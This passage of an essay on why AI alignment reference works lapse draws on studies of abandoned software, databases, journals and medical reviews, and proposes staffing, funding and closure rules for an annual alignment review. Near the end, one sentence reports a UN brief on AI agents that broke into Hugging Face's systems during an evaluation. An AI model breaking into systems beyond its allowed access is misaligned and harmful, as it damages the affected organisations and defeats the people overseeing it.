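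Coelho and Valente grouped the developers' reasons into categories, and none was lack of money, although 82 of the 118 who replied had received no funding. This is only weak evidence against the third explanation. Someone who never expected to be paid is unlikely to give the absence of pay as a reason, and some of the developers who lacked time might have found it if somebody had paid them. The survey also asked only people who had stopped, so it can't show whether funded projects stop less often.

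They then read 1,654 messages that users had left on the failed projects' pages, looking for rescue attempts. In five projects, volunteers offered to join as main developers, but the owners ignored the offers or did not accept them. One owner asked for a detailed plan first. Two owners handed their projects to somebody new, but the new maintainers made only minor changes. Any user could also copy the code and continue independently, but this seldom helped. The typical failed project had about 400 copies, but for three-quarters of the projects the most popular copy had 13 stars or fewer.

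These projects had all failed, so they included no successful rescues. To correct for this, Coelho and Valente took 348 projects that had nearly stopped, with five changes or fewer in a year, and checked them a year later. By then 182 had stopped and 35 had recovered, 14 of them by attracting new main developers. That recovery rate, about a tenth, is low for programs popular enough to rank among the top 5,000.

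Written instructions for new contributors might make a failed project easier to rescue. Of the failed projects, 16% had them, compared with 32% of a random sample of popular projects and 72% of the 104 most popular. But very popular projects have many strangers offering help, which gives them more reason to write instructions, so the instructions may be a result of success.

### The truck factor, and who takes over

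Software engineers measure how far a project depends on a few people by its truck factor, the smallest number of people whose departure (if they were hit by a truck, for example) would stall it. Avelino, Constantinou and colleagues (2019), in *On the abandonment and survival of open source projects*, calculated it from each project's record of changes. Their method scores how well each developer knows each file, based on whether they created it and how many of the changes they made. It then looks for the smallest group who count as the main developers of at least half the files.

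Suppose a program has ten files. Ana is the main author of four, Ben of three, Cleo of two and Dev of one. If Ana leaves, the others still know most of the program. If Ana and Ben both leave, seven files lose the person who understood them best, so the truck factor is two. If Ana were the main author of six files instead of four, the truck factor would be one.

The same method works for written projects if we count summaries or entries instead of files. By April 2021 Shah was writing most of the Alignment Newsletter, so its truck factor was one. If five people divided the Shallow Review's 70 entries evenly, any three of them would have written 42, which gives a truck factor of three. The measure can mislead because it depends on who wrote the existing text, not on whether the others could learn to do the work.

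Avelino and colleagues studied 1,932 popular GitHub projects in six programming languages. The truck factor, the number of developers whose departure would stall a project, was one in 57% of them and two in another 25%, so dependence on one or two people is normal even in popular software. In 315 projects, or 16%, all the main developers had left at least once. Projects with a truck factor of one accounted for two-thirds of these departures, only slightly more than their 57% share of the sample.

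A higher truck factor doesn't protect a project when everyone has the same reasons to leave. The Point Cloud Library, a large program for processing three-dimensional scans, had a truck factor of six. Five of its main developers had stopped by May 2014 and the last stopped in June 2015. The non-profit that had funded it stopped updating its website in 2014. Distill's editors, who also gave up together, are the nearest parallel in alignment.

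Of the 315 projects, 128 (41%) found new main developers, and in 86% of those cases one person was enough. Of these new developers, 64% arrived within a year of the previous ones leaving, 23% in the second year and only 2% in the fourth. If newsletters followed the same pattern, the Alignment Newsletter, which has not published an issue since July 2022, would now have very little chance of finding a new editor.

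The 41% is probably too high, because Avelino and colleagues counted a developer as gone only if somebody else changed the code at least a year after that developer's last change. The 315 projects therefore leave out any whose code stopped changing when its only developer left. They also leave out projects whose makers had labelled them as unmaintained. Shah's newsletter and Larks's review both stopped completely, so a study like this would have missed them. The one-in-ten recovery rate that Coelho and Valente found is probably a better guide for such projects.

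Avelino and colleagues also wrote to the rescuers, and 33 replied. Seventeen said they had taken on the work because they used the program themselves. One had been struggling with a few bugs and decided to fix them. Only five mentioned wanting to save the project. Twelve said that friendly and active owners had helped them get started. The most common barrier was lack of time, followed by being unable to get permission to change the main copy of the code, sometimes because the owner had disappeared.

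Users have less need to take over abandoned written work than abandoned software. A programmer whose product depends on a broken library has to repair or replace it, while a reader of a newsletter that stops can find some of the papers another way. Kirchner and colleagues, for example, used the bibliographic database of alignment papers without taking over its upkeep. The need for the owner's permission is a barrier in both cases, since only Shah or his publisher could have given somebody the newsletter's mailing list.

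Former contributors are the most promising successors. In 52% of the rescued projects, all the new main developers had already contributed before the old ones left. But having more contributors didn't make rescue more likely, as the rescued projects had a median of 32 developers when their main developers left, compared with 47 for the others. The rescued projects were also younger, at about three years old compared with four.

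Maintainers sometimes come back to projects they have abandoned. *Myth* (2024) summarises an earlier study of 18 open-source projects, in which every core developer took at least one break and 45% stopped contributing for a year or more. Those who had abandoned a project had a 35% to 55% chance of returning to it. So half a year of silence from a volunteer-run project, such as AXRP's in early 2026, is fairly weak evidence that the volunteer has left for good.

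### How long scientific databases last

Databases resemble alignment reference works more than software does, because most of their value depends on somebody adding new entries. *Longevity of Biological Databases* (Attwood, Agit and Ellis, 2015) traced 326 databases over 18 years. More than 60% had died by 2015 and another 14% were archives that nobody updated, so at most about a quarter were still working and up to date. *Beyond blast*, a later paper for microbiologists, explains that the databases came from a catalogue called DBcat and were counted as dead if the server didn't respond or if the search or another major function had failed.

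Friedrichs and Königs (2023), in *A web-based platform for the annotation and analysis of NAR-published databases*, checked 2,025 databases listed by the journal *Nucleic Acids Research* and found about 75% still available. They noted that this differed significantly from the earlier study's much lower figure. Most of the difference is probably because the journal adds new databases every year and removes dead ones, while Attwood and colleagues followed a fixed group as it aged.

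*25 Years of Molecular Biology Databases* (Imker, 2018) used the same journal but avoided this problem by going back to its old issues, which listed 1,727 databases, including the dead ones. Availability fell by 3.8% a year for databases that first appeared from 2001 onwards. Of those from 1991 to 2001, 39.5% still worked in the winter of 2016–17. That agrees well with the 1997 catalogue, so about three in five biological databases probably disappear within 15 to 20 years.

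In 2009 the journal's editors warned that senior scientists who neglected a database would lose the right to publish new papers in its annual database issue. Imker thought such expectations were effective, because researchers' willingness to share the data behind ordinary papers falls much faster than the availability of databases, by 17% a year. The comparison is loose, since keeping a website running differs from answering an email about an old dataset. But the journal's warning is one of the few cases in which academic credit depended on upkeep as well as on first publication, and alignment's maintainers have lacked credit for upkeep.

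Databases that were cited more were also more likely to survive. Of those in the top quarter for citations, 80% were still available, compared with 44% in the bottom quarter. This might mean that demand keeps a project alive, as the fifth explanation predicts, but staying available also brings citations. *Availability of web servers significantly boosts citations rates of bioinformatics methods* found that methods with a working website had a median of 17.9 citations, while those no longer available had 5.2. A database that is unavailable can't gain new users, so its low citation count is partly a result of its disappearance.

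Palaeontology, the study of fossils, is probably the closest match to alignment, because it is a smaller field in which volunteers enter much of the data. Dowding, Dunne and colleagues (2026), in *The billion-dollar case for sustaining palaeontology’s digital databases*, identified 118 open databases that researchers ran without the backing of a government museum or survey. Nearly half became inactive within five years, and fewer than 15% lasted ten. The main text gives 5% as the share that lasted more than 15 years, but the abstract implies about 15%.

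Dowding and colleagues found that databases were most likely to stop after about 5, 15 and 25 years, and they linked this to the five-year grants common in Europe and the United States. This is the best statistical evidence for the third explanation, that the money runs out. But grants also pay the people who do the work, and according to *Ten Simple Rules for Developing Public Biological Databases*, small laboratories build most databases, mainly with students and others in temporary jobs. When a five-year grant ends, the person who knows the database usually leaves, so a peak at five years fits the first explanation just as well.

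Biologists who describe individual losses also mix the two causes. *Key challenges for the creation and maintenance of specialist protein resources* calls databases that nobody maintains after the original paper "zombie databases", and lists lack of interest, lack of funding and the creator moving to another job among the reasons. *Databases of ligand-binding pockets and protein-ligand interactions*, which surveys tools for studying how drugs attach to proteins, found 26 of 79 databases completely unavailable. It mentions lost funding and departing webmasters, but also databases that others had made redundant.

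### Journals that vanished

Laakso, Matthias and Jahn (2020), in *Open is not forever*, found 174 free online journals that had vanished between 2000 and 2019, equivalent to 1.2% of the free journals in the main directory in 2019. They thought the true number was much higher. They counted a journal as vanished if it had stopped publishing and less than half of its volumes remained openly available. To find these journals, they compared directories from different years to see which titles had dropped out, then searched for traces in the Internet Archive, which keeps old copies of web pages.

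The vanished journals had published for a median of five years, and half were gone from the web within two years of their last issue. Long-running journals vanished too, including the *Durham Anthropological Journal*, which published from 1970 to 2013. Laakso and colleagues also found almost 900 journals that had stopped publishing but were still online. The same is true of Distill.

The five-year figure covers only journals that vanished, so it isn't the life expectancy of a new journal. It suggests that volunteer editors' enthusiasm often lasts about as long as a grant, even without one, though the study didn't record why any journal stopped. North America had 33% of the vanished journals but only 7% of the active ones. Laakso and colleagues suggest that universities there seldom reward work on free journals, which would support the second explanation. The gap may also have a simpler cause,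 such as a burst of early experiments by North American academics.

### How quickly a review goes out of date

Open-source developers can sometimes say that a program is finished, as 17 of those who answered Coelho and Valente did, but a review of research can't stay finished for long. The standard measurement of how long a review stays current comes from medicine, where a systematic review collects all the studies on one question by an explicit method. In *How quickly do systematic reviews go out of date?*, Shojania and colleagues (2007) took 100 reviews published from 1995 to 2005, each on a particular kind of drug, device or procedure, and looked for the date when new evidence would have warranted an update.

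The median systematic review lasted 5.5 years before new evidence substantially changed its findings on benefits or harms, according to a passage quoted in Trip Database's *how quickly do systematic reviews go out of date* (2007). Such evidence already existed on the day of publication for 7% of the reviews, and it appeared within two years for 23%.

If the same share of up-to-date reviews goes out of date each year, a median of 5.5 years means a yearly loss of 1 − 0.5^(1/5.5), or about 12%. At that rate, 22% would be out of date after two years, close to the 23% observed. The next table gives yearly loss rates for the other studies. It assumes that each rate is constant, which is a simplification, since Imker found that losses levelled off among the oldest databases.

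| Study | What counted as a loss | Loss reported | Loss per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imker | Database no longer accessible | 3.8% a year | 3.8% |
| Attwood and colleagues | Database dead | Over 60% in 18 years | At least 5% |
| Attwood and colleagues | Database dead or no longer updated | Over 74% in 18 years | At least 7% |
| Dowding and colleagues | Database inactive | Nearly 50% in 5 years | About 13% |
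| Shojania and colleagues | Review's conclusions overtaken | 50% in 5.5 years | About 12% |

People stop updating databases sooner than the websites fail, so finding an old reference work online is little assurance that anyone still maintains it. A review can become wrong about as quickly as a palaeontology database loses its maintainers.

The coverage formula in the fourth explanation counted only the hours needed for new research, but existing pages also need repair. Suppose a maintainer can write or rewrite 100 pages a year and 12% of all pages go out of date each year. Once the wiki has about 850 pages, rewriting old pages would take all of the maintainer's time and leave none for new ones, even if the field had stopped growing. At medicine's rate, the Longterm Wiki's 641 pages would need about 75 rewrites a year.

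Reviews of alignment probably go out of date faster than medical reviews. A medical review is usually about whether one treatment works, and a new trial takes years. A page on an alignment agenda can become wrong when a company releases a model or a team disbands. No comparable measurement exists for alignment, but somebody could make one by taking the 2023 Shallow Review and asking researchers when each entry first became misleading.

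Medicine has had trouble keeping up with even the slower rate. Donegan pointed out in *An encouraging assessment of methods to inform priorities for updating systematic reviews* that Cochrane, an international network that produces such reviews, had completed 3,298 of them by October 2007 and had a policy of updating each one every two years, which works out to 4.5 updates a day. Updating only the 12% whose conclusions changed each year would have meant about one a day, but reviewers would still have had to search for new trials to learn which reviews those were.

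### Money or a host?

The studies disagree most about whether money or an institutional home keeps a project going. Attwood and colleagues found that most of the surviving databases were important to their institution's main focus and had its core support. The palaeontology evidence suggests that grants keep projects going. Half of the vanished journals, 86 of 174, were affiliated with a university, learned society or other research organisation, which suggests that an institutional home isn't enough.

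The vanished journals are weaker evidence about the value of affiliation than they appear, because Laakso and colleagues compared them with active journals by region and subject but not by affiliation. If more than half of all free journals have an academic affiliation, then affiliated journals vanished less often than the rest. Many of these affiliations probably provided little more than space on a university's server, whereas the surviving databases did work that their institutions needed anyway. MIRI's revival of its own newsletter is a small example of the same difference.

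Institutions also choose what to support, and *Managing the life cycle of a portfolio of open data resources* (Gabella, Duvaud and Durinx, 2021) describes how the Swiss Institute of Bioinformatics does this. Its scientists maintain more than 160 databases and tools, and it selects a small number of them for long-term support using 27 indicators, including scientific quality and use. It spends close to 11 million Swiss francs a year on them, more than half of it from the Swiss government. The chosen databases would probably have outlived the others to some extent without this support. Gabella and colleagues work for the institute, so they have an interest in concluding that institutions are good for databases, but their explanation, that most databases depend on grants shorter than their own plans, is reasonable.

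Some projects have lasted a long time with little money. Dowding and colleagues describe the Neptune Sandbox database of fossil plankton, which one expert at a Berlin museum maintained with funding in only 16 of the years since 1990. It outlived most databases with better support. Then a cyberattack on the museum cut off access to it, and people are now restoring it with the help of copies that others had stored elsewhere. One committed person with free hosting can evidently keep a database going for decades, but the database is then at risk if anything happens to that person or the host.

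The evidence seems to favour a host whose own work depends on the project, but such a host also provides secure funding. To separate the effects of the two, researchers would need cases in which one changed and the other didn't. Dowding and colleagues mention a possible case, a US National Science Foundation programme that used to fund scientific databases for three years at a time. It now offers three years to build up, up to ten years of main support in competitive stages, and three years to wind down. If databases at similar universities last longer under the new terms, funding matters in its own right. If they still stop when their founders leave, the universities' willingness to replace people matters more.

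## Arrangements that have kept reference works going

Some reference works have run for decades, even as their maintainers changed. Their organisers decided in advance who must update each part, who pays, and what happens when somebody leaves. Each of these rules addresses a particular reason that reference works lapse, and each has a drawback.

### An encyclopedia, a physics review and medicine's living reviews

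The *Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy* is a free online reference work that the philosopher Edward Zalta started in 1995 with two entries. It now has well over 1,700. Each area of philosophy has a subject editor, who proposes topics and finds an expert to write each entry. The author agrees to keep the entry current, and the editors set a deadline for a substantial revision, usually four or five years later. If the author doesn't want to revise it, the editors can commission a new entry from somebody else. The editors save a fixed copy of the whole encyclopedia four times a year, so a citation still leads to the text it refers to.

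This arrangement deals with two of the causes of lapse. Each author looks after one or two entries, so a departure leaves a small gap, which a subject editor is responsible for filling. Authors also get credit for upkeep, because those who keep revising keep their names on entries that their colleagues cite. Since 2022 the encyclopedia's citations have listed Uri Nodelman as editor alongside Zalta, so the founder now shares the top job.

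To keep the encyclopedia free, its organisers asked university libraries to help build an endowment, a fund whose managers invest the money and spend only the returns. The target was a little over $4 million. A cautious 4% return would provide about $160,000 a year, enough for one or two staff. Stanford University also contributes, and the authors and subject editors work unpaid. The revision schedule would be too slow for alignment. If entries went out of date at the 12% a year measured for medical reviews, 47% of them would be out of date after five years.

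Particle physicists divide the work in a way that is easier to copy. The Particle Data Group, an international collaboration based at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, has compiled measurements of particles since the 1950s and publishes a new *Review of Particle Physics* every two years. More than 200 physicists contribute, most for a small part of their time, and a small paid staff coordinates them. One person enters a published measurement into the database, and somebody from the experiment that produced it checks the entry. When a contributor leaves, a colleague can quickly learn their one narrow task.

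Public agencies in the United States, Japan and Europe have funded the Particle Data Group for decades, partly because nearly every particle physics experiment uses its tables. Alignment has no comparable set of agreed numbers. Readers of Rohin Shah's Alignment Newsletter largely wanted his opinion, which nobody can check against an experiment.

Cochrane, the medical review network, has a rule for when to stop updating a review constantly. In its living reviews, which it began trying in 2017, review teams search for new studies at short intervals, often monthly, and quickly add any that matter. A review is suitable if its question matters to people making decisions, the existing evidence leaves the answer uncertain, and new studies are likely to appear soon. When one of these conditions no longer holds, the team can return to occasional updates or stop updating altogether. An alignment wiki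 could use the same rule to retire pages about agendas that nobody works on any more, so that its maintainer wouldn't have to keep rewriting them.

Cochrane lost funding despite its good rules. In 2021 the National Institute for Health and Care Research, a British public funder, announced that it would stop funding Cochrane's UK editorial groups in March 2023. These were about 20 of the roughly 50 groups that helped authors choose questions and prepare reviews. Many of them closed, and Cochrane moved much of the editing to a central service. The published reviews stayed online, but authors lost editors who knew their subjects. Cochrane was large enough to reorganise after a loss that would have stopped a small project.

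### Government-backed reports on AI safety

The largest synthesis project in AI safety, the *International AI Safety Report*, relies on governments. It came out of the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in England, where the participating governments wanted a shared account of the evidence on advanced AI. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist and Turing Award winner, chairs the report. The first edition appeared in January 2025 and the second in February 2026. Besides alignment, it covers what AI systems can do, how people misuse them, and how AI affects jobs.

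According to Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), the chair, two lead writers and several chapter leads directed a writing team of more than 30 people for the second edition. Outside specialists read early drafts. A combined draft then went to senior researchers, companies, civil society groups, and a panel nominated by over 30 countries and international organisations. The writers considered all the comments but had full discretion over the text, which makes no policy recommendations.

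A secretariat runs this process. The UK government commissioned the 2026 edition and houses the secretariat in its AI Security Institute, according to *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026), a press release from the chair's office. Bengio and colleagues name nine staff there and five more at Mila, an AI institute in Quebec. If all 14 worked full time at the $118,000 a year used earlier for a researcher, they would cost about $1.65 million a year, around thirty times as much as the Alignment Newsletter. Some of them probably have other duties, so the actual cost may be much lower.

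The secretariat of the *International AI Safety Report* keeps the knowledge of how to produce an edition, so writers can come and go without anyone having to work out the process again. The report's second Key Update (2025), a short supplement published in November, named 13 people in the secretariat. All 13 were still there when the full edition came out three months later, along with one new colleague.

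Fixed editions go out of date. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues wrote that AI agents could reliably complete some coding tasks that would take a human programmer about half an hour. By December, the strongest models could often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. The team had foreseen the problem in October 2025, when it wrote in the foreword to the first Key Update of the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) that the field was moving "too quickly for a single yearly publication to keep pace", and promised shorter updates between editions.

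The team also narrowed the subject. The 2025 edition covered bias, privacy, copyright and the environmental effects of AI. The 2026 edition left these out to concentrate on risks from the most capable systems, partly to avoid duplicating the work of a new United Nations scientific panel. Shah also dealt with growth by narrowing, but he did so alone and as his interests changed. The report's team consulted others first and told readers what it had dropped.

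The UN panel has a firmer legal basis than the report. The General Assembly created it by a resolution in August 2025, so it doesn't depend on one government's continued interest. It has 40 members from all regions. It released a preliminary report on July 1, 2026 and will publish its first comprehensive one in 2027, according to the UN (2026). But Bengio also co-chairs the panel, so if he left or fell ill, both projects would lose a leader.

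Neither project is old enough to show that governments will keep paying. The *International AI Safety Report* has had two editions, and a British government with other priorities could end its support, as the health research funder did with Cochrane. The report's open licence would let anyone copy and adapt the last edition, but volunteers would find it hard to repeat a process that involves 30 countries.

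### Wikis inside a forum

Hosting a reference work on a forum is much cheaper. LessWrong connects its wiki to the tags that users put on posts, so a tag's page shows a short article on the subject above the posts with that tag. The team already runs the site for its discussions, so keeping the wiki online costs almost nothing extra.

Arbital remained online after the company closed, but one LessWrong user dreaded looking anything up in it because it was slow and confusing to navigate. In February 2025 the LessWrong team imported Arbital's pages into its own wiki and rebuilt some of its features, including alternative versions of a page for readers with different backgrounds. Yudkowsky's explanations of alignment are now on a site that alignment researchers already use, and readers no longer depend on one that nobody is developing.

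The Effective Altruism Forum's wiki can keep its lists of posts current more easily than its written introductions. In a June 2025 copy of its page on the *Alignment Newsletter*, the introduction still said that Shah "continues to run it", almost three years after his last issue. The list of posts below can stay up to date because users add tags as they post, which takes seconds. Revising the introduction takes longer, and nobody is responsible for doing it.

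So hosting a wiki on a forum solves the problem of paying for hosting, but only partly solves the problem of finding people. It works best for a wiki whose main value is the list. Some readers of the Effective Altruism Forum's wiki said they used it for the list, and one doubted that detailed articles by volunteers added much. Explanations like Arbital's still need an author. The wiki's future also depends on the forum's, and both of these forums depend on donations.

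### A new journal for alignment

Jess Riedel, who helped build the lapsed bibliographic database, is now helping to start a peer-reviewed journal for foundational research, mainly theory and concepts. MacKinlay and Riedel (2026), who announced the journal in *An Alignment Journal*, think neither machine learning conferences nor online forums review such work well.

The journal's two founders are its managing editors and run operations. They expect to hand their work to operations staff and eventually to an editor-in-chief. By September 2026 they had appointed eight senior editors, who make the scholarly decisions and can appoint or remove one another. *The Alignment Journal* (2026), the post that introduced the team, also lists seven advisers, a software lead and a head of operations. The journal operates legally under a non-profit called Principles of Intelligence, and the founders expect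 to set up an independent legal entity later. In September they were inviting selected authors to submit and planned to open submissions to everyone in October.

The journal will pay its reviewers, which is unusual in academic publishing, but not its editors. A follow-up post, *An Alignment Journal* (April 2026), gives a planned fee of $500 to $2,000 for each review and an average cost of about $3,000 a paper. Under the suggested schedule, a reviewer earns $100 plus $20 a page, with that total doubled for an excellent review, and $100 more for each week the review arrives before a four-week deadline. Writing a public guide to the paper earns another $300. An excellent review of a 20-page paper, two weeks early and with the guide, would earn (100 + 20 × 20) × 2 + 200 + 300 = $1,500. Twenty papers a year at $3,000 each would cost $60,000, about as much as a year of the Alignment Newsletter.

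The public guide, or "reviewer abstract", is the part closest to synthesis. A reviewer describes what the paper contributes, what its weaknesses are and who should read it, which is much of what Shah did in his summaries and opinions. The managing editors tried this with the proceedings of ODYSSEY, a 2025 conference, offering $100 for each abstract. They had feared arguments between reviewers and authors, but there were very few. The trial cost about $850 a paper. As of the April post, they had not yet sent the payments or asked the reviewers what they thought of them, so it is too early to say whether the money improved the reviews.

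This plan addresses several of the problems that exhausted Distill's team. The editors' unpaid work should be lighter because they moderate the discussion and leave the detailed reading to the reviewers. The journal won't publish interactive articles, because the founders think the effort outweighs the benefit. They were also ready to start with plain PDFs if converting papers into web pages proved too slow.

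But the journal does little for people who maintain a survey. It accepts synthesis that gives real insight and rejects surveys "without deep synthesis". The published version of an article is permanent. When editors consider extended versions of conference papers, they don't accept added background or references as enough new material. A researcher could therefore earn credit for writing an alignment survey there, but apparently not for correcting it every year.

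The journal's funding is secure for only the first year. The AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, which pools money from several donors, is paying for that year, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund is adding to it. When a reader asked about funding from AI companies, someone on the team answered that a successful journal would attract many funders and that an unsuccessful one wouldn't need them. This is probably too optimistic, since QURI spent seven years raising money one year at a time for tools that people used. If grants run out, the journal could follow the example of the physics journal *Quantum*. A commenter pointed out that *Quantum* has lasted about ten years on volunteers' work and author fees of around $700, which are easily waived.

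MacKinlay and Riedel also promised a test for deciding whether to close the journal, which none of the nine projects had. They will publish its turnaround times, reviewers' workloads and authors' satisfaction, and will continue only if the community responds well and the editors still think the journal is better than having none. Accepted papers will stay online even if the journal closes. The test would be stronger with a date and a threshold, because editors who are already committed to a journal can nearly always find some positive feedback.

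### What a staffed Alignment Newsletter might have looked like

Shah and his readers discussed several of these arrangements in April 2019. *Alignment Newsletter One Year Retrospective* set out three ways to cover more research. Shah could pay a small team to spend more hours writing summaries. He could let anyone submit a summary and write only the opinions himself, since correcting a summary might be quicker than writing one. Or he could write good guides for new summarisers so that each needed less training. He preferred to summarise a smaller share of the research and add the remaining papers to his spreadsheet as links without summaries.

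The reader who proposed an independent publisher for the newsletter suggested funding it with a grant or with subscriptions, like Stratechery, a business newsletter thought to earn over $1 million a year from people paying $10 a month. Shah replied that an organisation would have a high fixed cost and not much benefit. He expected the newsletter to double in length if he worked on it full time, and he thought people already didn't read all of it.

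The newsletter was too small to support itself through subscriptions, so a grant was the realistic option. Paying one person $118,000 a year from $10 monthly subscriptions would have required 983 paying subscribers, more than it had in total.

CHAI adopted part of the first and third ideas that September, when it offered summarisers pay and standardised the newsletter's procedures. But it did not add a second editor or specify who would choose one. The reader's proposal might have solved that, because even an organisation with only one employee has to decide who fills an empty post. Shah was right that readers didn't need a longer newsletter, but he could have used the extra money to pay a deputy instead of writing more, an option neither he nor the reader discussed.

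### Cheaper practices

A maintainer without a host can still make a lapse less likely or less harmful in several ways. The hours in this table are illustrative.

| Practice | Cause of lapse it answers | Hours or cost |
|---|---|---|
| Announce a fixed term, with six months' notice before it ends | The maintainer drifts away | 2 hours |
| Name a deputy, who produces one issue in six alone | The maintainer leaves or tires | 30 hours of training, then a net saving |
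| Publish the data and scripts under an open licence | The field outgrows one person, or a successor can't reach the owner | 10 hours |
| Deposit a final version in a public archive and date every page | None, but readers are less likely to trust old text | 5 hours |
| Set money aside for hosting and corrections | Nobody pays for upkeep | $300 to $1,000 a year |

A fixed term works better than an open-ended promise because the maintainer can stop without admitting to being tired. Shah's rolling commitment continued until he decided to stop, whereas a two-year term would have ended unless he decided to continue. The length of notice matters too, since a year's notice would have given Larks's volunteer the chance to watch him produce an edition.

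Naming a deputy early also gets readers used to another voice. In *Alignment Newsletter Three Year Retrospective*, Shah wrote that other researchers would probably pick quite a different set of articles from his. A reader who had already seen a deputy's choices every sixth week would be less likely to unsubscribe when the deputy took over.

Open data lets people build on a project after it stops, and sometimes makes a formal successor unnecessary. Riedel and Deibel's database was useful to Kirchner and colleagues because they could copy it. Without a licence, a cautious institution may not reuse a spreadsheet even when its owner wouldn't object. But a maintainer can't publish subscribers' email addresses, so somebody else needs access to the subscriber list before the maintainer leaves.

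Archiving protects readers more than it protects the project. The most useful step is to put the date of the last check at the top of each page, which costs almost nothing. If the Effective Altruism Forum's page on the newsletter had carried "last checked in May 2022", readers in 2025 would have known to doubt it. Setting money aside, as Gooen did for four years of QURI's upkeep, keeps such pages reachable. The same fund could pay somebody to spend a day every three months correcting the worst errors and marking dead links, which would cost about $1,800 a year at $57 an hour.

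### A worked design for an annual alignment review

An annual review probably suits a modest budget best, partly because the staff can rest between editions. This design is close in scale to the 2025 Shallow Review. The design's figures are all illustrative.

A host organisation, such as a university centre or a non-profit that does alignment research, employs an editor and a deputy part time. Six section writers each write and sign 12 of the 72 entries, and outside specialists check them. A programmer maintains the database and the website. The team starts work in September and publishes in December.

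If the Shallow Review's 3,300 candidates grew by 20%, there would be about 4,000 links to sort. If software discarded the half that are most clearly irrelevant, the editors would look at the remaining 2,000, plus a random 200 of the rejects to see what the software had wrongly discarded. The table assumes five minutes per link, which is about how long Shah thought he would need to decide whether to include something.

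| Task | Who does it | Hours a year |
|---|---|---|
| Judging 2,200 links at 5 minutes each | Editor and deputy | 183 |
| Writing 72 entries at 3 hours each | Section writers | 216 |
| Checking 72 entries at 1 hour each | Outside specialists | 72 |
| Revising the headings, editing and writing an introduction | Editor | 200 |
| Database and website | Programmer | 80 |
| Corrections, 2 hours a week for 50 weeks | Deputy | 100 |
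| Total | | 851 |

At $57 an hour, the work costs about $48,500 a year, or about $53,000 with 10% added for the host's administration. At $100 an hour, which may be nearer to what people with offers from AI companies would accept, the total is about $94,000. If the number of links keeps growing by 20% a year, sorting them will take about 37 more hours the following year, which adds $2,100 at the lower rate. A funder should therefore plan for a rising budget or a narrower subject.

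One grant for three editions would spare the editor from reapplying every year. At the lower rate, it would come to about $160,000. Another $9,000 or so would be set aside for closing the review, to cover 100 hours of work on a final version and ten years of web hosting. An endowment that spends 4% a year would need about $1.33 million to fund the review permanently, roughly a ninth of what the Long-Term Future Fund paid out between January 2022 and April 2023.

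The editor serves for two editions. The deputy co-edits the second edition and then takes over, and the host advertises for a new deputy straight away. If the editor leaves early, the deputy becomes editor that day, without a vote or a search. The host must announce any vacancy that lasts more than three months, so that outsiders know they can apply.

A deputy can make a review much more likely to last, provided the host replaces whoever leaves. Suppose each person has a 25% chance of leaving in any year. A review with only an editor, and no way to replace them, has a 0.75⁴ = 32% chance of lasting four years. With a deputy, and a host that fills any single vacancy before the next year begins, the review stops only if both leave in the same year. The chance of that is 0.25² = 6.25% a year, so the review has a 0.9375⁴ = 77% chance of lasting four years. This assumes that the two decide independently.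 The deputy would be no protection if a new AI company hired both people in the same month, so the host should avoid choosing two friends from the same research group.

Each February, somebody outside the team tests whether the review should close. They draw 50 names at random from the staff lists of alignment organisations and ask each person to name one thing they did because of the review, such as reading a paper or contacting a researcher. Anyone who doesn't reply counts as not using it. If fewer than 10 people can name something in each of two consecutive years, the host closes the review and publishes the final version.

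The test's error rate depends on how many people really use the review. If 30% of those on the lists would reply with an example, the chance of getting fewer than 10 examples from 50 people is about 4% in any one year and about one in 600 for two years in a row. If only 10% would reply with one, the chance of closing after two years is about 95%. At 20%, that chance is about one in five, so the test would let a moderately useful review continue for some time. These figures are less exact if the same people are too busy to answer every year, but the test still gives the host a reason to close that doesn't depend on anybody's mood.

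The host should also close the review, without a survey, if it has advertised for an editor for six months and found none, because another edition would probably be late and poor. It should do the same if someone else's review covers most of the same work and is better. The team should then offer its database and mailing list to that review's editors.

### Objections to permanent institutions

Institutions are slower than individuals. Shah had his newsletter ready for the public in less than two months. When MacKinlay and Riedel announced their journal, they hoped for the first submissions in April 2026 at the earliest, and in September they were only beginning to invite authors. They had to recruit boards, find a fiscal sponsor and agree on a scope before they could review anything. A large body can be quick when its members agree that something is urgent. According to the UN's *Key Risk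 Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), the UN panel published a brief on September 21, 2026 about AI agents that had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, an AI company, that summer while OpenAI was evaluating them. The panel published quickly by releasing the text unedited. A small alignment review could also publish quickly by posting its database each month and saving the checked prose for December.

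An institution's staff also have an interest in its survival. The people who decide whether a journal still does good are often its editors, who will have friends, salaries or reputations at stake. Secure funding makes this worse, since an endowed review can continue after its readers have left, but maintainers need enough security to turn down other jobs. Funding three editions at a time, with an outsider testing whether the work still does good, seems a reasonable compromise, though it will sometimes close a review that was about to improve.

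Permanent reference works may also discourage better successors, as Distill's editors feared their journal was doing. A funder who already pays for one annual review has an easy reason to refuse a second. This effect is hard to measure because nobody records the projects people decide not to start. But failed projects can also put readers off the next one, as Shah feared. Both effects probably exist, and failures are the greater risk for a field with as few maintainers as alignment.

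The concern about influence is harder to answer. In his 2019 retrospective, Shah worried that nearly everyone in the field read his newsletter. If he repeated a belief, readers might adopt it and then grow more confident in it because their colleagues held it too. He wasn't very worried, since he thought only ideas he repeated often could spread this way, and the view he criticised most, Bostrom and Yudkowsky's account of the problem, remained popular among researchers. An institution's annual review would repeat itself far more, because newcomers would learn which agendas exist from the same headings each year. Changing the editor every two years would help a little. An open database would help more, because a researcher who thought the headings were wrong could publish a rival review from the same list of papers without spending 183 hours sorting them again.
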